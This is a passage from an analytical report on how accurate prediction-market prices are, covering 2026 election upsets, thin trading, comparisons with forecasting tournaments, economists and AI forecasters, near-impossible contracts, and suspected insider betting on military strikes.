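Safe races also make errors in the close ones hard to see in the overall win rate. Suppose an exchange lists 500 races with favorites at 99.5 cents and 50 with favorites at 80 cents. If all the prices are right, about 97.7 percent of favorites win. If the 80-cent favorites win only 60 percent of the time, a very large error, the overall rate is still 95.9 percent.

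According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub*, the Washington Post examined hundreds of 2026 primaries and found that candidates priced between 70 and 80 percent won 75 percent of the time. Kalshi claimed that outcomes priced at about 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time, but did not provide the underlying data. Both results cover the middle of the price range, so they provide little evidence about candidates priced at 5 cents.

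### Thin trading and concentrated wallets

The trading volume behind a price varies widely from race to race. By Radde's figures, the presidential race drew 94 percent of all election trading on the two exchanges in 2024. In 2026, without a presidential race, congressional races drew $1.87 billion and governors' races $638 million.

*Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races as they stood on August 10. It found that 87 percent had less than $10,000 of trading, though the group's press release applies that percentage to a somewhat broader set of markets. In the small markets that had offers waiting, $100 was enough to move the price by 5 cents or more in 69 percent of cases. A $100 purchase could therefore raise a hopeless candidate's price from 3 cents to 8, and a newspaper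 that quoted the new price would report a chance nearly three times as high.

Few people trade in most of these markets. Only 39,820 wallets, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency, had bet on the 2026 congressional races on Polymarket, and one person can own several. The top 1 percent of wallets accounted for 68 percent of the volume, and ten wallets for 17 percent. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also reports that only ten markets had reached 1,000 participants, about the size of a typical political poll.

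Comparing a market to a poll is misleading because only the poll needs a large representative sample. A few well-informed traders can set an accurate price if they have enough money and trade for profit. Crane and Strumpf tested this idea, which economists call the marginal-trader hypothesis. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. People who made a single trade placed 73 percent of their volume on Harris and had the lowest returns. Those who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 percent of all volume, placed 64 percent of their main-contract volume on Trump, and had the highest returns. Among people who made more than 100 trades, the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home area.

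In the same paper, Crane and Strumpf found a weaker version of this separation on PredictIt in 2016, where registered Democrats placed 36 percent of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans placed 58 percent. They attribute the difference to the $850 limit, which stopped profit-seeking traders from outweighing partisan ones.

The best-known case of concentrated holdings is a French trader called Théo, who had $42 million in outstanding bets on a Republican victory in 2024, spread over four Polymarket accounts. DL News reports that he held more than 20 percent of the YES shares on Trump at one point, while the largest holder of Harris shares had 7 percent. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested at the time that manipulation explained the high Trump price, but withdrew the suggestion when the trader's identity and motive became known. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win*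 (2024) argued that the trader had moved the price toward the truth at his own expense, since each purchase raised the price of the next. That is plausible, but the argument depends on Trump having won, because the same purchases would have looked like one rich man's mistake distorting the odds if Harris had won.

The evidence on whether thin trading hurts accuracy is mixed. Kalshi's thinly traded House contracts did badly against a model in 2024, but in the summer of 2026 the House markets did slightly better than one, when most of them had hardly any volume. Concentration among a few traders is more worrying for longshots than for close races. Pushing a candidate from 50 cents to 55 takes a lot of money in a busy market, and other traders can gain a lot by betting against the move. A seller who corrects an 8-cent price that should be 3 cents earns at most 8 cents on a 92-cent stake.

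### Favorites who lost

Kalshi and Polymarket both put Francesca Hong's chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor on August 11, 2026, at about 95 percent, but she lost to David Crowley by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara answered critics with "5% is not 0%." *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Polymarket deleted a post that had put Hong's chance at 96 percent.

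Polls did no better than the markets at predicting Hong's defeat. Every recent poll had put Hong at least 20 points ahead, according to Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026), and even a poll from Crowley's own side had her leading by 19. Traders with no other source of information had good reason to be confident. Traders can adjust prices for the polling error they expect, but the price will include any error that nobody expects.

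Other election results that year also surprised traders. In May, Representative Thomas Massie lost a Republican primary in Kentucky after Kalshi's traders had put his chance at about 75 percent. In June, the television personality Spencer Pratt had a similar chance of reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he finished third. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), also reported that favorites with odds as high as 90 percent lost national elections in Brazil and Serbia, and that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket were still divided over Israel's next prime minister three days after the polls closed. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) counts Democrat Annie Andrews's midterm win in conservative South Carolina as a notable miss for the markets.

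If these favorites had chances of 95, 75, 75, 90 and 90 percent, the probability that all five would lose was about one in 32,000. That calculation would be right only if someone had chosen the five contests before the results came in, but journalists chose them afterwards because the favorites had lost.

A fair test includes all the favorites at a given price, even those that got no coverage. If prices are accurate, one in twenty favorites priced at 95 cents should lose.

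| Independent contests with a 95-cent favorite | Expected losers | Plausible range | Chance of at least one loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0–1 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 0–3 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 1–9 | 99.4% |
| 300 | 15 | 8–23 | almost certain |

An exchange that lists several hundred elections a year should therefore produce several upsets like Wisconsin's every year, and a year without any would be evidence that favorites were underpriced. Less extreme favorites add many more upsets. With 100 favorites at 95 cents, 50 at 90 and 50 at 75, about 22 would lose in an accurate market, so an article could list many failures even if the prices were right.

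One upset is some evidence that markets underestimate longshots. Crowley's win is twice as likely if the true chance was 10 percent as it is if the true chance was 5 percent. But each win by a 95-cent favorite is slightly more likely if the longshot's true chance is 5 percent, by a ratio of 95 to 90, so about 13 such wins cancel one upset. Someone who remembers Hong's loss and forgets the next 13 favorites who won will conclude that markets underestimate longshots, whether or not they do.

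For *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) downloaded the prices for every 2026 primary that either exchange had listed. He found that they were fairly well calibrated, though longshots were slightly overpriced, even with Wisconsin's primary included. He doubted that the prices added much to the polls, since betting as if the polls were right would also have been a good strategy.

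In some races, though, the markets did better than the polls. In the Democratic primary for a Texas Senate seat in March, a polling average had Jasmine Crockett ahead of James Talarico for nearly the whole campaign. *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race* (Lovinger, 2026) reports that traders put her chance below 40 percent within a week of her entering the race, and Talarico won. On the same day, the markets got the Republican primary for the seat wrong.

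### The report that bettors overrated favorites

On October 30, 2026, four days before the midterms, the news site El-Balad published *Betting Markets Overrate Favorites in Midterm Election Predictions* (2026). The article reported that bettors had been too confident about favored candidates in competitive primaries. It gives no sample, prices, method or list of primaries. It is probably a rewrite of work by NBC News, but the only evidence for this is a subheading that reads "NBC News Analysis".

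If the finding held generally, longshots would be underpriced, but most of the evidence from Intrade, Kalshi and the Iowa markets suggests the opposite. For the 2026 primaries, the Washington Post found that prices of 70 to 80 percent were accurate, and Yglesias found that longshots were slightly overpriced.

Both results could be true if the analysis covered only some primaries. Its definition of "competitive" could also have created the pattern. If 100 favorites each cost 90 cents and 90 of them win, the price is well calibrated. But an analyst who defines a competitive race by its final margin might drop 60 favorites who won easily. That leaves 30 winners and 10 losers, so favorites at 90 cents appear to win only 75 percent of the time. Choosing the races by their polls or prices before the vote would avoid this error.

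Overconfidence in primaries is plausible, though. Primary voters can't rely on party labels, many decide late, and pollsters find it hard to predict who will turn out. If traders consider a 20-point lead as safe in a primary as in a general election, they will overprice the favorite. The late prices of weather contracts show that real-money traders can make this kind of error.

Results from enough primaries could show whether 95-cent favorites lose one time in ten or one time in twenty. By the formula given earlier, this would take about 185 independent contests with favorites at that price. The exchanges listed hundreds of primaries in 2026, but only some had a favorite near 95 cents.

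## Markets against forecasting teams, economists and AI forecasters

Statistical models of elections need polls and past results, but most wars, epidemics and bank failures have no equivalent data. AI systems and groups of people can still estimate probabilities for any of these events, and several studies have compared their forecasts with market prices on the same questions.

### A randomized comparison

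The best evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned more than 2,400 of its volunteers to a market or to a prediction poll, in which each forecaster gives the probability of an event. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compares the two methods on 261 events over two seasons. Poll forecasters worked alone or in teams and competed on their Brier scores, while traders competed on their earnings. Because assignment was random, a difference in accuracy cannot be explained by better forecasters choosing one method.

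In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. The team polls were more accurate than the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, then moved the combined result away from 50 percent. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls cut errors by 10 to 20 percent.

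A later experiment shows how much each part of the formula contributes. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) studied 535 volunteers in the tournament's market who had to state their own probability with every order. They traded on 113 yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The tournament's Brier scores ran from 0 to 2, twice the range used so far, so the figures below are half the published ones.

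| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Most recent fifth of stated probabilities only | 0.125 |
| Same, with more weight on accurate forecasters | 0.109 |
| Same, moved away from 50 percent | 0.105 |
| Average of the last figure and the market price | 0.105 |

The final formula's lead over the market was small enough to be luck. The average of the formula and the price had the same score as the formula alone but beat the price more consistently, on 85 percent of the questions, and its lead over the price was statistically significant. Traders could see the price when they stated their probabilities, so the experiment shows that asking people for probabilities adds information to a market, but not that it could replace one.

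*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared team polls with markets on 136 questions from the tournament's last season. Among ordinary forecasters, the error scores were 0.102 for team polls and 0.108 for the market. Among elite forecasters, drawn from the top 2 percent in earlier seasons, they were 0.078 and 0.087. Neither gap between polls and markets was significant. The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of method, since the elite groups' errors were about a fifth lower even though the groups were only a third of the size.

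### What the tournament can say about rare events

Moving a forecast away from 50 percent greatly changes small probabilities. Dana and colleagues' formula squares the odds, which is equivalent to a recalibration slope of 2. If the weighted average of people's answers is 5 percent, the published forecast is 0.28 percent.

The scores barely show whether such a change is right. Atanasov and colleagues tried two slopes on the elite market's prices. A slope of 1.32, which fitted the previous season, improved the score from 0.087 to 0.081, and a slope of 1.75, chosen in hindsight, improved it to 0.079. The two corrected scores are nearly equal, but the first slope turns a 5-cent price into 2.0 percent and the second turns it into 0.6 percent.

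Some of the tournament's questions concerned very unlikely events, such as whether India or Brazil would become a permanent member of the UN Security Council before March 2015. Nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event, so any count of the questions below 5 percent would be a judgment based on their wording. Even a generous count would fall short of the 400 or so independent events needed, as calculated earlier, to distinguish a forecaster who says 3 percent from one who correctly says 1 percent. The four seasons had 482 settled questions in total, and many of them, such as those on national elections, had much less certain outcomes.

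Errors on rare events also can't explain the gaps between methods. If all 113 questions in Dana and colleagues' study had a true chance of 2 percent, and the market price was 5 percent while the formula gave 2 percent, the market's score would be worse by 0.0009 on average, about a tenth of the gap in the table. The rest must come from questions with larger errors.

### Real money and play money

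Each trader in the tournament started with $10,000 in play money and could earn a place on the leaderboard and a chance to join the elite group by trading well. Atanasov acknowledged that strong real-money incentives and thousands of traders might have improved the market, and that nobody had tested this.

The classic test of whether real money makes prediction markets more accurate is *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004). It found that prices on NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, were about as accurate as those on TradeSports, a real-money one, for the same American football games. But real money may add little accuracy on football, since fans can all read the same statistics. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel and colleagues, 2010) found that betting markets were only slightly more accurate than opinion polls across thousands of football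 games. The 2004 test also included almost no rare events, because professional teams hardly ever start a game with less than a 5 percent chance of winning.

A newer comparison covers a wider range of subjects but comes from a company with an interest in the result. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports on 1,141 settled questions from May 2014 to July 2026 at Hypermind, a play-money market that awards prizes. With prices grouped into 5-point bins, the average gap between the price and how often the events happened was less than one percentage point. That is a good result overall, but at a price of 2 cents, a one-point error would mean a true chance of 1 or 3 percent.

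Play money could help or hurt forecasts of rare events. A play dollar earns no interest elsewhere, and a disaster doesn't change how much a trader needs it, so two of the distortions described earlier mostly disappear. But traders still have limited play money and may prefer to use it on questions that settle soon. They also lose no real money if they buy longshots for fun.

Market design also affected accuracy in the tournament. In its third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 people to either an order book, like those on Kalshi and Polymarket, or a market with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The automated market was more accurate over 147 questions, scoring 0.106 against the order book's 0.123, a significant difference. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in each question's life. Both conditions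 are common for contracts on unlikely disasters, though professional market makers on today's exchanges may do some of what the program did.

### Kalshi against economists

Economists publish forecasts of the same statistics that traders bet real money on, so their accuracy can be tested against each other. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's forecasts since 2022 with two benchmarks. For inflation and unemployment, the benchmark is the Bloomberg consensus, which summarizes a survey of economists just before each release. For the Federal Reserve's interest rate, it is futures, which are contracts that banks and investors trade on the average rate in a month. The table shows the average error in percentage points on the day of the announcement.

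| Figure | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi was never significantly worse than the economists, and it was significantly better only on overall inflation. Even that advantage is less secure than it looks, because there were 18 comparisons with the Bloomberg consensus, using Kalshi's mean, median and most likely value and two measures of error. Three were significant at the 10 percent level, but about two would be expected by chance if Kalshi were no better. Only one was significant at the usual 5 percent level.

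The interest-rate result is significant, but one meeting accounts for the difference. In September 2024 investors were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and Kalshi's traders put more weight on the half-point cut, which the Federal Reserve made. Five months before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the professional forecasters in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey.

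### Kalshi's full distributions

Kalshi's main advantage over most surveys is that its contracts cover a whole range of outcomes. On July 22, 2025, a contract that paid if the top of the Federal Reserve's target range was above 4.00 percent after its December meeting had last traded at 40 cents, and one that paid if it was above 4.25 percent had last traded at 22 cents. The difference implies an 18 percent chance that it would be exactly 4.25 percent. No other actively traded market provides probabilities across the range of outcomes for unemployment, economic growth or a particular Federal Reserve meeting.

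The method is least reliable for extreme outcomes. If neighboring contracts trade at 3 cents and 2 cents, the method gives the outcome between them a 1 percent chance, and a one-cent error in either price changes that to zero or 2 percent. If both trade at the one-cent minimum, that outcome gets a zero percent chance. Diercks and colleagues warn that the outermost contracts trade so little that their prices may be out of date. Using the midpoint between bids and offers made the forecasts less reliable, because spreads on unlikely outcomes are sometimes very wide.

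To test Kalshi's distributions, the economists recorded where in each one the published figure landed. If the distributions are accurate, each tenth should contain a tenth of the figures. The distributions for interest rates and for inflation without food and energy passed. Those for overall inflation and unemployment were on the borderline of failing because low values came up slightly too often. Traders had therefore paid somewhat too much for contracts on high inflation and high unemployment. People value money more when prices are rising or jobs are scarce, so this fits a value of money after the event (k) above 1. It would also fit traders overestimating the chance of bad outcomes.

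Kalshi's prices for severe outcomes were also higher than the surveys' forecasts. During 2025 its traders gave much higher probabilities than professional forecasters did to inflation above 4 percent and to a shrinking economy. Neither happened that year, but one year is too little evidence to show which forecasts were more accurate. The monthly tests also have too little data. Inflation and unemployment each had at most about 50 releases in the period, and if an extreme result had a 2 percent chance each time, there would be a 36 percent chance of seeing none in 50 releases.

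### AI forecasters

Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities without betting, runs a contest series in which AI bots answer the same questions as professional forecasters. The professionals were narrowly ahead from January to April 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. On questions from May to August, a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professionals finished in a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

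These points are differences in the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. If the bots gave the actual outcome a 60 percent chance, a lead of 0.26 points means the professionals gave it about 60.2 percent, and a lead of 20 points would mean they gave it about 73 percent.

One rare event could reverse a lead as small as 0.26 points. Suppose the bots put an event at 3 percent and the professionals put it at 1 percent. If the event does not happen, the professionals gain 2 points. If it happens, they lose 110 points, which lowers their average over 100 questions by 1.1 points. Most winning bots avoid such losses by keeping every forecast between a fixed minimum and maximum, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). A minimum of 1 percent lowers a bot's score by only about one point on an event that can't happen. But a bot with that minimum can't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from a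 one-in-ten-thousand event in its forecasts.

AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup.

Neither contest tests bots against a real-money market. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer, because some of its questions come from Polymarket and other forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had scored worse than the price they saw. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The two that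 came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its top forecasters. Copying the price would have tied with it, so most AI systems made their forecasts worse on average by departing from it.

The institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems now match elite human forecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, since teamwork and frequent updating helped make polls accurate in the tournament.

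If an AI system correctly forecast 1 percent on every ForecastBench question that the market priced at 2 cents, its average Brier score on those questions would be only 0.0001 better than the market's.

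## Contracts on wars, fallen leaders and near-impossible events

A few event contracts covered events that almost certainly could not happen, so the right forecast is known, unlike for most tournament questions. Their prices should have been close to zero, and any gap between the price and that forecast directly measures the error.

### Trump's contracts after the 2020 election

Almost every major news organization had called the 2020 US presidential election for Joe Biden by November 7. Sethi notes that in late November, after a decisive number of states had certified their counts, PredictIt's prices still gave Donald Trump about a one-in-eight chance. Johnson (2024), in *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*, reports that Biden contracts in Georgia, Michigan, Arizona and Pennsylvania still cost about 90 cents deep into December, even though those states had already formally ratified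 his victory.

Having to tie up money until the contracts settled can't explain these prices. A NO share on Trump bought at 87.5 cents would have returned 14 percent by the January inauguration. A trader who could earn 7 percent a year elsewhere would have had reason to sell an impossible contract at any price above about 1 cent.

PredictIt's rules explain more of the gap. The exchange kept 10 percent of profits and 5 percent of withdrawals, so a trader who planned to withdraw the money would lose by selling a worthless contract below 5.5 cents. The $850 limit also kept anyone from betting heavily against Trump. Someone who spent all of it on NO at 87.5 cents and then withdrew everything would have made about $61. Stershic and Gujral found in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* that PredictIt's prices were chronically wrong compared with those on the Iowa markets, and they discuss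 its profit fees and contract limits as causes.

Sethi defends the November price. He argues that the attempt to overturn the result, which ended in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, came close to succeeding. People involved may have had PredictIt accounts, so the price could have reflected information about their plans. If he is right, Trump's true chance was well above zero, and the contract on the presidency is a poor test of how markets price impossible events.

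Johnson reports that in PredictIt's market on the margin of victory in the 2020 presidential election, most of the money against Biden was on Trump winning by 280 or more electoral votes, at prices as high as 9 cents in late November. Trump had won 232 votes and would have needed at least 409, which meant reversing the result in states as Democratic as California. Even a successful attempt to overturn the election would have produced a much narrower margin. Johnson concludes that the buyers were expressing loyalty to Trump.

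### The return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025), a blog post written three days after trading opened, reports that the price had reached 5 cents and then settled at 3. Buyers of YES were offering about $13,000 to anyone who would bet against them, but collecting all of it required locking up more than $1 million until the end of December, for a return of about 1 percent.

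With nine months left, a trader who could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere had no reason to sell a contract on an impossible event for less than 2.9 cents, and the price was 3 cents, almost exactly at that minimum. Traders bet some $3.3 million on the question during the year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). The 5.5 percent gain went to people who bought NO when the price peaked in April, and it beat the yield on US Treasury bonds, according to Coinlive's summary of the report.

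The next year's version attracted far more money without becoming more accurate. Polyguana's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027* (2026) shows a price of 4 cents with 290 days left, after $43.8 million of trading. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027* gives a later price of 2.1 cents. Tied-up money could explain this fall, since the overpricing it can sustain shrinks as the deadline approaches. But the price of any event that is equally likely on every remaining day would also fall, so the decline alone doesn't show the cause.

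It is harder to explain why anyone bought YES. Sincere belief is a weak explanation, because a believer would have little use for dollars after the Second Coming, so k in the earlier notation would be close to zero. The blog post suggests instead that buyers expected NO holders to need cash later in the year, perhaps to bet on an election, and to sell their shares at a loss. A YES share bought at 3 cents could then sell for 5 or 6, even though everyone knew the contract would never pay.

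The same thing had happened in 2024. In late October, a Harris victory in Kentucky, a safe Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents on Polymarket. By election day the price had risen to about 1.5 cents as NO holders sold to raise cash for other bets. Harris's chance was about 0.1 percent in Silver's model, but people who had bought at 0.3 cents could sell for five times as much. Buying NO at 98.5 cents and receiving a dollar within a week returned more than 100 percent at an annual rate, so savings account interest rates are a poor guide to the value of cash on an exchange during a busy week. In June, a Democratic victory in Kentucky had cost 6.5 cents when its chance was about 1 percent.

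The table compares these prices, in cents, with the limit set by tied-up money. It treats the Trump and Jesus events as impossible and, for Kentucky, uses the probabilities above.

| Contract | When | Price | Limit if the alternative pays 4% | Limit if the alternative pays 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump remains president (PredictIt) | Late November 2020 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Trump wins by 280 or more (PredictIt) | Late November 2020 | up to 9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
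| Democrats win Kentucky (Polymarket) | June 2024 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Harris wins Kentucky (Polymarket) | Election day 2024 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jesus returns in 2025 (Polymarket) | Nine months left | 3 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Jesus returns before 2027 (Polymarket) | 290 days left | 4 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Polymarket's payments to market makers may also have supported the price of the Jesus contract. Commenters under *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* point out that when a contract trades below 10 cents, a maker must post both buy and sell orders to earn daily rewards. Some people therefore bid for YES shares that they considered worthless.

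An impossible contract helps gauge how much of a low price has nothing to do with probability. If the Jesus contract costs 3 cents, a 3-cent price for a coup contract with the same deadline is no evidence that a coup has any chance. If the coup contract costs 8 cents, sellers apparently see a chance of about 5 percent or more, because otherwise they could earn more by selling it than by selling the Jesus contract.

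### Large bets on military action

Military contracts show the opposite error, with cheap shares paying off more often than their prices implied, at least for people who made large bets. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi examined 435,672 contracts that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. They defined a longshot bet as one wallet buying at least $2,500 of a contract within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. They found 66,425 such bets, made by 10,944 wallets on about 3 percent of the contracts.

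These bets won 14 percent of the time overall, 25 percent in politics, and 51.8 percent on military and defense contracts. Since a winning share that cost 35 cents or less pays at least 2.86 times its price, staking the same amount on every military bet would have earned an average profit of at least 48 percent. The two researchers conclude that insiders with confidential knowledge of the decision probably placed some of the bets, but they acknowledge that a high win rate could also come from luck or from prices that were wrong for other reasons.

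Even a large number of bets can produce a result by luck if many of them depend on one event. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on the evening of Saturday, June 21, 2025. Polymarket had listed separate contracts on whether a strike would happen by each of several dates. Traders placed 19 longshot bets on the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts, all of which won, and one on the Friday contract, which lost. The win rate was 95 percent, but all 20 bets depended on when a single operation happened.

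A study of many strikes would have the same problem. If every bet cost 35 cents and the bets were spread evenly across independent events, it would take about 31 events or more to make a 52 percent win rate hard to attribute to luck. At an average price of 20 cents, fewer than ten would be enough. The researchers report neither the average price nor the number of separate military events behind the 52 percent.

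Without an average price, the other win rates are hard to interpret too. The overall figure of 14 percent, which Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi describe as in line with expectations, would mean that buyers lost about 30 percent of their money if the bets cost 20 cents on average, or gained about 40 percent if they cost 10 cents. Because the cutoff is 35 cents, the study also covers many events that aren't rare. A strike priced at 30 cents is likely enough that a government should already be preparing for it, and evidence about such prices doesn't transfer to a contract at 2 cents.

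The restriction to large bets also matters, because someone who spends $2,500 in an hour has probably studied the question more closely than someone who spends $20. The win rate of large buyers shows that some traders can find underpriced contracts, but the average buyer can still lose money, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found for political longshots.

The period was also unusual. Traders placed about $9 million of the $35 million in winning political longshot bets during the first ten weeks of 2026, when the United States raided Venezuela and struck Iran. Kendler-Kretsch told Task & Purpose, for *Military insiders may be betting on operations more than previously known*, that "Statistically, low-probability events are just happening." Even if buyers at 20 cents won a fifth of the time over many years, they would win far more often in years when several wars broke out.

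### Testing the insider explanation

If insiders explain the military win rate, their bets should show other signs of inside knowledge. Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi looked for such signs in the type of contract, the timing of the bets and the records of individual wallets.

They expected the most insider trading where a small group decides for an institution, as in military operations, central bank decisions and government appointments. Longshot bets on these contracts won 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.5 percent for contracts that the public decides, mostly elections. But military contracts account for $9.3 million of the $15.3 million that traders spent on winning bets where a small group decides. If winning military bets were about as large as the others, longshot bets on the non-military contracts won only about 16 percent of the time, less often than bets on contracts the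 public decides. On that assumption, the higher win rate is specific to military contracts, and there is no sign of similar leaks from central banks or ministries.

The timing of winning bets is not clear evidence of inside information. In the last 12 hours before military contracts closed, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of six two-hour periods. But the researchers counted back from when Polymarket settled each contract. As in the earlier coup example, this would produce a cluster of winners in the final hours even if nobody had inside information.

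Some of the late winners may also have bought after the event. A trader who sees the first videos of explosions can buy YES before slower traders withdraw their offers. Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi removed purchases made after the strike from their chart of the June 2025 contracts, but they don't describe doing the same for the overall win rate.

In the wallet records, 18 percent of wallets that bet on institutional decisions won at least 90 percent of their longshot bets, compared with 11 percent of those that bet on elections. A wallet with a single winning bet has a perfect record, as the researchers note, and so does one with four winning bets on the same strike. The comparison would be more informative if it counted each wallet once per event.

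The June 2025 strike provides stronger evidence because its timing was hard to guess. Tension had been rising for weeks, but the operation used decoy bombers and long-range stealth aircraft, so there was no visible buildup just before it. Eight wallets placed the winning longshot bets and made $1.8 million in total. Four of them had win rates of 99 percent or more in these contracts and sold almost nothing before settlement, although most winning traders took some profits early. A trader certain of the outcome would hold a volatile position to the end, but so would a stubborn or careless one.

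The clearest individual case is the US prosecution of Master Sergeant Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces soldier. Task & Purpose reports that prosecutors charged him with using classified information to bet on the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. They allege that he helped plan the operation, opened a Polymarket account on December 26 and bet about $34,000 between December 27 and January 2. The bets paid $409,000. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty in April 2026.

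### Why a price can be right too late

Prices were low in the days before these operations. Van Dyke's alleged stake and payout imply an average price of about 8 cents in the week before the raid on Venezuela. The 19 winning bets on the June 2025 strike cost $164,292, which also works out to an average of about 8 cents a share if they produced the whole $1.8 million profit. Prices in all three contracts then jumped together in the hours before the strike. A week before the February 2026 strike on Iran, the contract on it cost 20 cents.

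A low price before an event that happened doesn't prove the price was wrong, but the strikes do show that some people had better information that the price did not yet reflect.

Insiders have reasons to trade late. Commanders can postpone an operation, so a bet placed a week ahead might lose even if the plan is real. Early buying also raises the price of the insider's next share, and a soldier may learn the date only a few days before. Polymarket's narrow deadlines make waiting more profitable. In 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, a YES share cost 10 cents on average for an attack on one named day and 43 cents for an attack within a period longer than a week. Someone who knows the exact day earns far more from the one-day contracts.

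Other traders then follow the insider. Kendler-Kretsch described an "explosion of tools" that search Polymarket's public trading records for suspicious bets and tell subscribers to copy them. Fifty people may buy within minutes of one insider, which moves the price much faster than the insider's money could alone. The final price may be very accurate, but it comes only hours before the event, too late for most governments and businesses to do much to prepare.

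Insiders are also much more likely to raise a low price than to lower it. With YES at 10 cents, someone who knows that a strike will happen can earn 900 percent, while someone who knows that it won't can earn only 11 percent by buying NO, which is hardly worth the risk of prosecution. Confidential knowledge that nothing will happen therefore rarely affects the price.

Makers who expect insiders protect themselves by charging more. Suppose a strike has a 2 percent chance, and 100 people will each buy one YES share whatever happens. If a strike is coming, 50 insiders will also buy one each. A maker who sells to everyone at a price of p earns 100p if there is no strike and loses 150(1 − p) if there is. These balance when

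0.98 × 100p = 0.02 × 150(1 − p)

which gives a price of about 3 cents for a 2 percent event. Insiders can therefore make a contract too expensive in the many months when nothing happens, and still leave it far below what they know in the days before an attack. An archive that records only the last price before settlement will miss the second error.

New identification rules may reduce this kind of trading on US exchanges. Kalshi already requires government-issued identification, while Polymarket's main exchange identifies its users only by their wallets. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that US exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. If the rule deters insiders, prices in the last hours may become less accurate while prices a month ahead barely change.

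### Disputed settlements

An exchange's settlement can differ from what happened. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. Commenters under the Jesus post report that such a vote settled a contract on a US–Ukraine minerals deal as YES in March 2025, although no deal had been made. They add that a few wallets hold most of the tokens, that holders may bet on the contracts they vote on, and that the system rewards voting with the majority. These are complaints from traders, some of whom had lost money, so they are better evidence of how disputes arise than of how often they do.

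The possibility of a wrong settlement matters most for rare events. Let q be the true probability, a the chance that the exchange wrongly settles a real event as NO, and b the chance that it wrongly settles a non-event as YES. The break-even price is then

p = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

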